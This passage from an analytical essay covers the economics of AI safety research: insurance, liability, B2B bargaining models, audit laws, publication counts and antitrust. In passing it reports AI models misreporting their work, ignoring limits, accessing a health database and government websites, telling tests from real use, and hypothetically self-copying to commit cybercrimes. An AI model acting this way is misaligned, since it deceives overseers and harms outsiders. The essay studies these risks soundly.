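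OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that customers would probably have wanted. It was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without human help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI had also paused training of some capable models while it strengthened its safeguards.

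OpenAI doesn't seem to have put a figure on any of this, but rough arithmetic suggests how large L could be. If a new model would add $200 million a month to profits, a method with a 20% chance of fixing the model one month sooner is worth $40 million, which is more than the research in the example cost. A two-week pause would also waste about $100 million for a developer that rents 100,000 processors at $3 an hour each and can't use them for anything else. The L of 10 in the example may therefore be much too low for a method that arrives when a developer needs it.

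However, the method would have to fix the right problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but worse at respecting limits. An interpretability method that showed when a model was misreporting its work could have been valuable. Formal verification could have been too, because a developer can write some permissions as logic and check each action against them, much as Amazon does with access policies. Agent foundations offers no tool that OpenAI could have used that month.

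Much of this loss concerned customers, because a model that lies about its work is also a bad product. Other failures in 2026 affected outsiders. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database, and NDTV Profit mentions agents that accessed government websites. The patients in that database had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and OpenAI had no sales to lose among them. OpenAI did face public scrutiny, which probably made it more cautious, but nobody can say what fraction of the harm it bore through that scrutiny.

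### What customers pay for

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what business customers pay for a model's safety, as distinct from its quality. The two are hard to separate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. An airline that wants to avoid such an order will prefer a more accurate model, and it will describe that accuracy as a matter of quality as often as one of safety.

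*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses a distinction from the economics of accidents to explain which safety work the market rewards. Product accidents hurt customers, while non-product accidents hurt other people, such as those living near a leaking waste plant. Competition already encourages developers to prevent small, frequent product accidents, because a developer that stops its models from inventing facts will win customers. It does much less to prevent rare catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. A customer choosing between two models cannot tell that one is slightly less likely to do this.

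There is some evidence that customers want protection from the smaller risks. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups sell AI-related insurance, though so far the policies cover only small and medium-sized product accidents. Trout works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has inside knowledge of this market and an interest in its growth.

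Insurance gives a developer a way to earn money from good evidence of safety. If an insurer thinks there is a 5% chance a year that a customer's AI system will cause a $20 million loss, it has to charge at least $1 million a year. If an interpretability method or a formal proof persuades the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the minimum falls to $200,000. A developer with 100 such customers could save them a total of $80 million a year and charge more for its model. But the insurer has to believe the evidence, so the developer would have to let someone examine the method.

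### Safety spending when a developer sells to other businesses

Many people who use a language model never deal with its developer. They use a chatbot that some other business has built on the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much of the value of safety reaches the developer through such a chain. One provider sells model access to competing businesses, for instance travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider doesn't. Events happen in this order:

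1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains separately with each agency over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

With slightly simplified notation, an agency's cost per sale is

c = c₀ + b / (y + x^ρ)^β

where x is the number of safety examples the provider trains on and y is the number the agency adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model would be c₀, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the provider do as much good as 100 from the agency.

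Each agency tops up the provider's training to a target level, beyond which more examples cost more than they save. Suppose the target is 300 examples. If the provider's data are worth 100, the agency adds 200. If the provider doubles its contribution to 200, the agency adds only 100, and the chatbot is no safer than before. The provider's extra work saves the agencies money, but it makes the chatbots safer only once the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target.

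The provider has to bargain with the agencies over what they save, so it usually gets only part of the savings. Suppose the agencies pay a fixed subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still add examples of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will train on a quarter as many examples as would maximise everyone's combined profit. The agencies would gain from jointly paying the provider to train on more, but each bargains alone. The provider trains on even fewer examples when it charges by the token (a fragment of text), as developers commonly do with businesses.

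The agencies can instead spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer agency takes business from its rivals. This fits Trout's point that competition works fairly well for accidents that customers notice.

Harm that neither the agencies nor their customers pay for has no effect on the fee, so the provider has no reason to prevent it. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also excludes this harm. In an extension that includes harm to consumers, the ideal amount of safety spending can fall, because safer training makes chatbots cheaper to use and agencies then serve more people. That exposes more people to the accidents that happen no matter how well the model is trained.

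The model is a poor guide to the largest risks because Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. It also has little bearing on theory, because firms in the model make AI safer by collecting examples. A theory that made each example more effective would correspond to a higher ρ or β, but the provider would still have to share the benefit with the agencies.

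### Research spillovers and insurance

Trout argues that developers undersupply exploratory safety research because others can use the findings and because the costs are fixed and upfront. Competition can make the fixed-cost problem worse. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $1 per customer. A developer with 60 million customers would profit from developing it, but none of four developers with 15 million customers each would.

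Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them after release, as evidence that they neglect catastrophic risks. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% thought safety research should have higher priority. Respondents were more likely to answer "much more" when the examples they saw didn't include everyday problems such as biased decisions. This is suggestive, but researchers in most fields would like more of some kind of research, and the respondents weren't asked whether the benefits would justify the cost.

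An insurer can gain from research that no single company would pay for. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that studies crashes and rates vehicles, partly on whether their headlights dazzle oncoming drivers. A carmaker can't charge those drivers for a better headlight. An insurer with a large share of the market may well insure them too, so it saves money when a better headlight prevents a crash.

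Trout wants governments to require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would pay claims for all the developers, so a safety method that reduced claims at any of them would save it money. In effect, the developers would be paying for some of their research together. Trout acknowledges that insurers rarely cooperate as well as car insurers have.

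Such a mutual might fund the interpretability result in the earlier example, but probably not the agent foundations result. If its policies covered every loss in the table, it would save 8 on the four developers' own losses, compared with 2 for a single developer. Adding the 9 that comes back from outsiders' benefit makes 17, which is still less than 30. Trout similarly concludes that insurers won't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, but might pay for tests of dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and possibly interpretability. Trout says systems with formally verifiable guarantees need scientific breakthroughs, so a mutual may not fund those either.

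The history of nuclear power gives Trout's proposal mixed support. American operators had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but it didn't prevent the accident. Afterwards, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers the result unusually effective self-regulation, but the operators cooperated only after seeing how badly one company's mistake could damage them all.

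AI developers may share a reputation in the same way. If a rival's accident would cause a public backlash against the whole industry, a developer benefits when its rivals become safer. This gives it a selfish reason to share a safety method with them. That reason won't persuade a developer that is more worried about falling behind its rivals. Trout suspects many start-ups fear this more than they fear a lawsuit over a rare disaster.

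### Liability

Liability is the most direct way to raise s, since it makes a developer pay people who were never its customers. Its effect on safety spending depends partly on who was paying for the harm before. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody spends more on safety. Liability for harm that nobody was paying for can increase safety spending, because it makes each accident more expensive. It can also reduce spending if much of the cost is for accidents that training can't prevent, since the business becomes less profitable and the provider has less to gain from improving it.

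Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't own enough to pay for the harm it causes. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $100 billion, s could not exceed 10% even if a court held the developer entirely responsible. Insurance raises the limit only slightly. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim but that many start-ups could not. The leading start-ups have since become much larger. A developer that the economy depends on may also expect a government bailout, which could weaken the effect of liability.

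The legal standard affects whether liability rewards new theory or only the use of old theory. Under negligence, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. In 1928, two tugboats each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. Their captains had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no reliable radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could likewise hold an AI developer liable for not using a published interpretability method. That would increase demand for the method, but developers would have little reason to invent the next one, since they can't be negligent for failing to use a method that doesn't exist.

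Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It therefore gains from any new way of preventing harm, including one it has to invent. Trout has argued for strict but limited liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. Such a rule would give developers a better reason to fund alignment theory than negligence liability does, although they would still discount a benefit that might be decades away.

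EU countries have to apply a new product liability directive from December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and lets people claim for injuries or damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless, even if they never bought the product. It doesn't cover data leaks caused by insecure code, so people affected by those have to rely on data-protection law. Unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time wasn't good enough to discover the defect.

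That defence could discourage interpretability research. A method that reveals hidden faults in neural networks makes those faults discoverable, and a published method is more likely than a secret one to count as part of scientific knowledge. A developer that expects a method to reveal faults it can't fix may be better off commercially if nobody publishes the method. It would be more willing to fund methods that both find and repair faults.

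### Audit and disclosure laws

Most safety practices are still voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. It found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make such practices legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on new models at release. Its fines are limited to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the profits from a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes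 effect in January 2027, is similar.

A requirement to show that a model is safe can create customers for a safety result. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of safety. A regulator that doesn't trust such tests may want evidence from inside the model, and developers would need interpretability methods to get it. Similarly, if a regulator accepted machine-checked proofs for insulin pumps, manufacturers would have a reason to buy a world model and a specification for formal verification.

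The same requirement can force the developer to release the result. Regulators and auditors can't judge evidence without knowing how the developer produced it, and if the law calls for the state of the art, they have to know what that is. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe and justify what they leave out. A regulator will also hesitate to require a method that only one company can use, since that company could then dictate terms to its rivals. When an industry standard includes a patented method, the standards body usually asks the owner to license it on reasonable terms.

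A developer could still gain overall. Suppose an audit law doubles the commercial value of the interpretability result from 100 to 200, because every developer now needs the method, but disclosure cuts the inventor's share from 40% to 10%. Suppose penalties for unsafe models also raise s from 1% to 4%. The inventor's return becomes 20 + 10 + 36 = 66, compared with 59 before, because it loses 20 in commercial income but gains 27 from harm it no longer has to pay for. With s still at 1%, its return would fall to 39. A law that forces disclosure without making harm more expensive for developers can therefore weaken the incentive to do the research.

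Setting the standard at the right level is difficult. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what the agencies already choose has no effect. A higher one increases safety spending, but if it is too high, agencies stop using the AI model or the provider leaves the market. An earlier model that Tsoy discusses, with one provider and one business customer, found that weak rules could reduce safety spending. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference partly to including competition and bargaining. Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety, which is much easier for bad travel advice than for an AI model that hides its intentions.

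Even a well-designed law may come too early for agent foundations. A regulator can require a developer to inspect a model's features or prove that a controller respects a limit on doses, but can't require a model to comply with logical induction, because nobody knows how to test a neural network for that. If penalties raised s to 4%, the agent foundations result in the example would return at least 38 to the developer, enough to cover its cost of 30 if the benefits were immediate and certain. With a ten-year wait and a 25% chance of success, that return would be worth less than 4.

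## What AI developers fund and publish

If developers paid for alignment theory only when they could profit from it, they would do a lot of research on interpretability and post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, because both can improve the models they sell. They would do some formal verification, mostly of software with a clear specification, and almost no agent foundations. They would publish only when it did their business little harm, for instance when rivals already knew a method or had no way to use it.

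Developers don't seem to publish what they spend on each kind of safety research, so the best evidence is counts of papers. These counts are a crude substitute because a paper may take one researcher a month or thirty researchers a year, and because they leave out secret research.

### Counting safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

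| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
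| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI fall under safety by design, along with attempts to copy the human brain in software, so together they account for at most two of the 80 papers.

The ranking is close to what the profit motive would produce. Delaney et al. would have expected this, because they also analysed how each topic affects a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its models.

 

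Work on human feedback makes models more helpful within months. Interpretability benefits customers less directly, by helping developers understand and improve their models. Delaney and colleagues thought safety by design was unlikely to make current models more useful and was too speculative for a law to require, so they expected developers to keep neglecting it.

The same report contains both the counts and the explanation, so the match between them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Delaney and colleagues were less successful in forecasting that model organisms would stay unattractive because they bring little income and could alarm the public. In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which teams audited a model it had trained to have a hidden objective, and OpenAI published work on how narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely. Delaney and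 colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue such work against its commercial incentives, but they left companies' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topic.

Values may also explain some of the interpretability research, since Anthropic wrote most of those papers. But the count probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the report, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy objected that the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the missing papers lacked the search terms in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. He had also counted Anthropic's short research updates, because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Adding the missing work would make interpretability look even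 more popular with developers and less concentrated at Anthropic.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample. They started with papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from five companies (Meta and Microsoft as well as the original three) and 795 from six American universities. A language model sorted them into eight categories:

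- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- safety of AI agents
- policy and governance
- risks after release

The companies concentrated on testing and alignment. But this sample can't show how much agent foundations research they do, because none of the categories is meant for it. For most institutions, the search also found only papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, so it would probably have missed a paper like the one on logical induction.

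The sample is more informative about research on harm to outsiders. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found a little over two university papers on generative AI for every company paper. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, but only 28 to the companies' 24 on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. This is what one would expect if profit guided the choice of topic, because customers notice invented facts, while misinformation often harms people who never bought the model. However, the numbers are small and come from keyword searches. Companies may also keep their research on misinformation private because a published finding could help someone sue them.

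A newer count covers papers by anyone, including developers. It used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers it found, 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and only 27 (1.2%) about agent foundations. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on only about a tenth of the safety papers, so academics, who don't need to profit from a theorem, seem to neglect agent foundations too. The choice of conferences may explain some of the gap, because researchers in agent foundations often publish elsewhere.

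Neither count of developers' papers includes Amazon, which has published research on the automated reasoning it uses to check access policies. So both counts probably understate how much verification AI companies do.

### Which developers pay for theory

Google DeepMind employs some theorists. Its safety teams in 2025 included the Causal Incentives Working Group, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The group uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do.

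*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, was one of the two safety-by-design papers in the 2024 count. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a house so that the heating switch turns on the air conditioning. An ordinary thermostat would keep flipping the switch whenever the house got cold, but a system that learned to stop would count as an agent. This work is agent foundations by most definitions, so at least one large developer has paid for some. Nelson expected firms with a wide range of products, like Google, to do basic research, but DeepMind also began as a research laboratory and may simply have kept some of its academic habits.

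OpenAI hired the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022 to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. His best-known result there was a method for watermarking text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word i a probability pᵢ. Aaronson's method uses a secret key to generate a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each word, then picks the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

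Each word still has probability pᵢ of appearing, so the text reads normally. But someone with the key can check whether the chosen words have unusually high values of r.

A watermark would help teachers check whether a student wrote an essay. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a working tool but hadn't released it. In a survey for the company, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried that people could evade the watermark and that it might stigmatise those who use AI to write in a second language. Still, Aaronson's work is an example of a sound theoretical result that can help outsiders but lose the developer customers.

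Developers also fund outside researchers. In 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute that supports work in areas such as complexity theory and game theory. OpenAI doesn't get exclusive rights to the findings, so it probably isn't contributing to get ahead of competitors.

### Why developers publish results they could keep

Hiring is probably the best commercial reason to publish. In a 2004 study of biologists who had received several job offers, the economist Scott Stern found that firms offered roughly a quarter less pay when they let scientists pursue and publish their own research. He compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which can make comparisons between people misleading.

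Suppose an interpretability researcher would accept $750,000 a year from a developer that lets her publish, but wants $1 million from one that doesn't. A team of 50 then costs $12.5 million less a year if it can publish. In the earlier example, four months of exclusive use of a new method was worth about $13 million, so a developer that finds one such method a year would do about equally well by publishing it or keeping it secret. Stern's figure may not apply to AI researchers, who can choose between unusually large offers, but even a smaller salary discount could offset part of the value of the lead a developer gives up by publishing.

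Published research also improves a developer's reputation with potential recruits. Delaney and colleagues thought that good interpretability work would impress technical experts, even though most customers would never notice it. A developer whose staff take part in open research can also better understand and use other people's results.

Publishing can also influence standards. A regulator can't adopt a test it doesn't know about, so a developer has a reason to publish tests that suit its own models. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that this could be harmless if the tests merely fit the company's way of working, but harmful if they look rigorous and are easy to pass. The incentive is less clear for interpretability. A developer that understands its models unusually well would have an advantage under a law that required explanations, but its research might also encourage governments to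 pass such a law sooner.

Companies can safely publish some results because readers lack what they need to use them. Philipp Hartmann proposed in a thesis that this partly explains why companies have done more AI research while corporate science in general has declined. A company with exclusive data can publish its methods and keep its advantage. Hartmann and Joachim Henkel developed the argument in a 2020 article. The argument would apply well to a method for finding rare failures in millions of private conversations. It is less convincing for sparse autoencoders, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own large models and could use whatever Anthropic published.

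Developers seem to publish less when publishing would hurt them more. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons, but note that it had also shifted from pure research to building Gemini. Work on robustness may be another example, since attackers can learn what to avoid from a paper on how to stop them. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively safe to publish. Its large share of published papers may therefore exaggerate its share of all safety research.

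### Do spillovers reduce research?

Nelson and Arrow expected firms to do too little research when much of the benefit went to others. But firms also learn from their rivals, which can make their own research more productive. Cohen and Walsh's *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (2000) tried to separate the two effects using Carnegie Mellon survey data from 54 industries.

Cohen and Walsh measured spillovers by the percentage of laboratories in each industry that had got an idea for a new project from a rival. The average was 43%. Spillovers, protection and research spending all affect one another. For example, secrecy reduces leaks, and more research gives firms more to leak. Cohen and Walsh therefore estimated five equations together, for research spending, spillovers and three ways of protecting returns.

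Industries with more spillovers did more research. Where the share of laboratories that got ideas from rivals was 10 percentage points higher, research spending was higher by about 0.9 to 1.5% of sales, depending on the statistical method. That is a large difference, since the average industry spent 2.4% of sales on research. A simpler method that ignored the mutual effects gave a difference of 0.4% of sales.

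Better protection was also associated with more research, although only the result for patents and other legal mechanisms was consistent. Secrecy had the weakest effect on spending and clearly reduced spillovers. Rough arithmetic with one set of estimates suggests that these two effects nearly cancel out. In an industry one standard deviation above average in secrecy, the extra protection would raise research spending by about 0.70% of sales, but firms learning less from one another would lower it by about 0.75% of sales. This ignores further feedback between the equations, and the estimate for protection is imprecise.

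Cohen and Walsh estimated a complicated set of relationships from only 54 industries, and they warned that their survey measures were probably inaccurate. A standard statistical test also did not confirm that they needed to estimate the equations together.

In a 2021 paper, Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied about 800,000 scientific publications by American companies from 1980 to 2015, along with the patents that cited them. They found that individual companies did more research when their own patents built on it, and less when their rivals' patents did.

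The two studies are compatible because they measure spillovers in opposite directions. Cohen and Walsh looked at what firms learn from rivals, while Arora, Belenzon and Sheer looked at what rivals learn from a firm. A developer would therefore like its competitors to publish while it keeps its own results secret. If every developer kept its results secret, each would lose the benefit of the others' work. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measure research by publications, so it can be hard to tell whether a company has stopped doing research or only stopped publishing it.

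Companies do more research when they use it themselves, and this finding is more relevant to agent foundations. The lack of any use for logical induction therefore explains developers' lack of interest better than the fear that a competitor will benefit.

### Why developers neglect agent foundations

Developers may also avoid agent foundations for reasons unrelated to who gets the returns. The table shows what else one would expect to see if each explanation were true.

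| Explanation | What one would expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't keep the returns | Universities and charities do much more of it | It is rare at academic conferences too |
| Researchers doubt that it will work | Non-profits also lose interest | MIRI has moved away from it |
| Few people can do it | Developers compete to hire those who can | Little public sign of this |
| It doesn't fit current models | Developers fund public theory that does fit | Anthropic funded the theory of superposition |

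MIRI's change of direction is good evidence that doubts about alignment theory can deter work on it. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI didn't need to profit from the research, so difficulty capturing the returns can't explain its decision. But its concern was partly about timing, since a sound theory could still arrive too late to affect the first very capable AI systems.

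A shortage of qualified people probably limits how fast the field can grow, but it doesn't explain why developers hire so few of those who are available. Developers' neglect of the field may also cause the shortage, because few students will spend years learning a subject that offers almost no jobs. AI systems that are good at mathematics will provide a test of whether the shortage is the main constraint. If it is, developers should start using such systems on agent foundations once the systems can replace some of the missing researchers.

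Poor fit with current models explains more. The theory of superposition was as easy to copy as logical induction, but Anthropic published it anyway. Unlike logical induction, it helped researchers study the networks Anthropic was already building. Delaney and colleagues also noted that developers would find it hard to abandon deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, without a well-researched alternative. Poor fit overlaps with the economic explanation, since it is one reason agent foundations has so little commercial value.

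A subsidy could help distinguish between these explanations. In the earlier example, the agent foundations result cost a developer 30 and returned 12, so a grant of more than 18 would make it profitable. If developers accepted such grants, the main obstacle would probably be their inability to capture the benefits. If they refused even government grants covering nearly the whole cost, they would more likely doubt the research or lack people to do it. Records of which research proposals developers reject, and why, would be even better evidence, but companies have little reason to release them.

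Guaranteed safe AI is different because it has a major funder that doesn't need to make a profit. The UK government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on the subject, while the three developers in the 2024 count published at most two papers on it. This fits the view that private firms leave valuable research to governments. But ARIA, which exists to fund risky projects, may instead be more willing than the developers to accept a small chance of success.

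### Joint research and antitrust law

Developers could also share the cost of research without a mutual insurer. For example, a method might cost $20 million to develop and be worth $8 million to each of four developers, even when all four have it. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $5 million and make a profit of $3 million.

AI developers already cooperate in some ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's fund for independent safety research and its voluntary information-sharing agreement, few details of which are public. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models and published the findings. Felstead suggests that developers could go further by sharing accident reports, pooling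 computing power for safety work, or building models together for use in tests.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead is mainly concerned with agreements that limit output, fix prices or divide up markets, and with exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A promise to pause development when models become too dangerous could look like a limit on output. Sharing a proof that a method works would be much less risky, unless the developers also revealed their prices or release plans. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that even unfounded fears of a lawsuit can discourage developers from working together.

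The law already gives joint research some protection. Under a federal statute first passed in 1984, courts have to weigh a research venture's benefits against its effects on competition. Partners that notify the government can limit any damages they owe to the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. But in 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had stated that such cooperation can benefit consumers. Felstead wants new guidance and possibly a law written for AI safety.

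Alignment theory is probably among the safest subjects for joint research, because it has so little to do with prices and products. But even if the four developers in the earlier example shared the agent foundations result and somehow kept all of its commercial value, they would lose money, because they would together gain 22 from research that cost 30. They would do better with interpretability, but each would have to give up the chance of a lead over the others. A developer that mainly wants its rivals to use a safety method can publish it without any agreement, though it then pays for all of the research itself.
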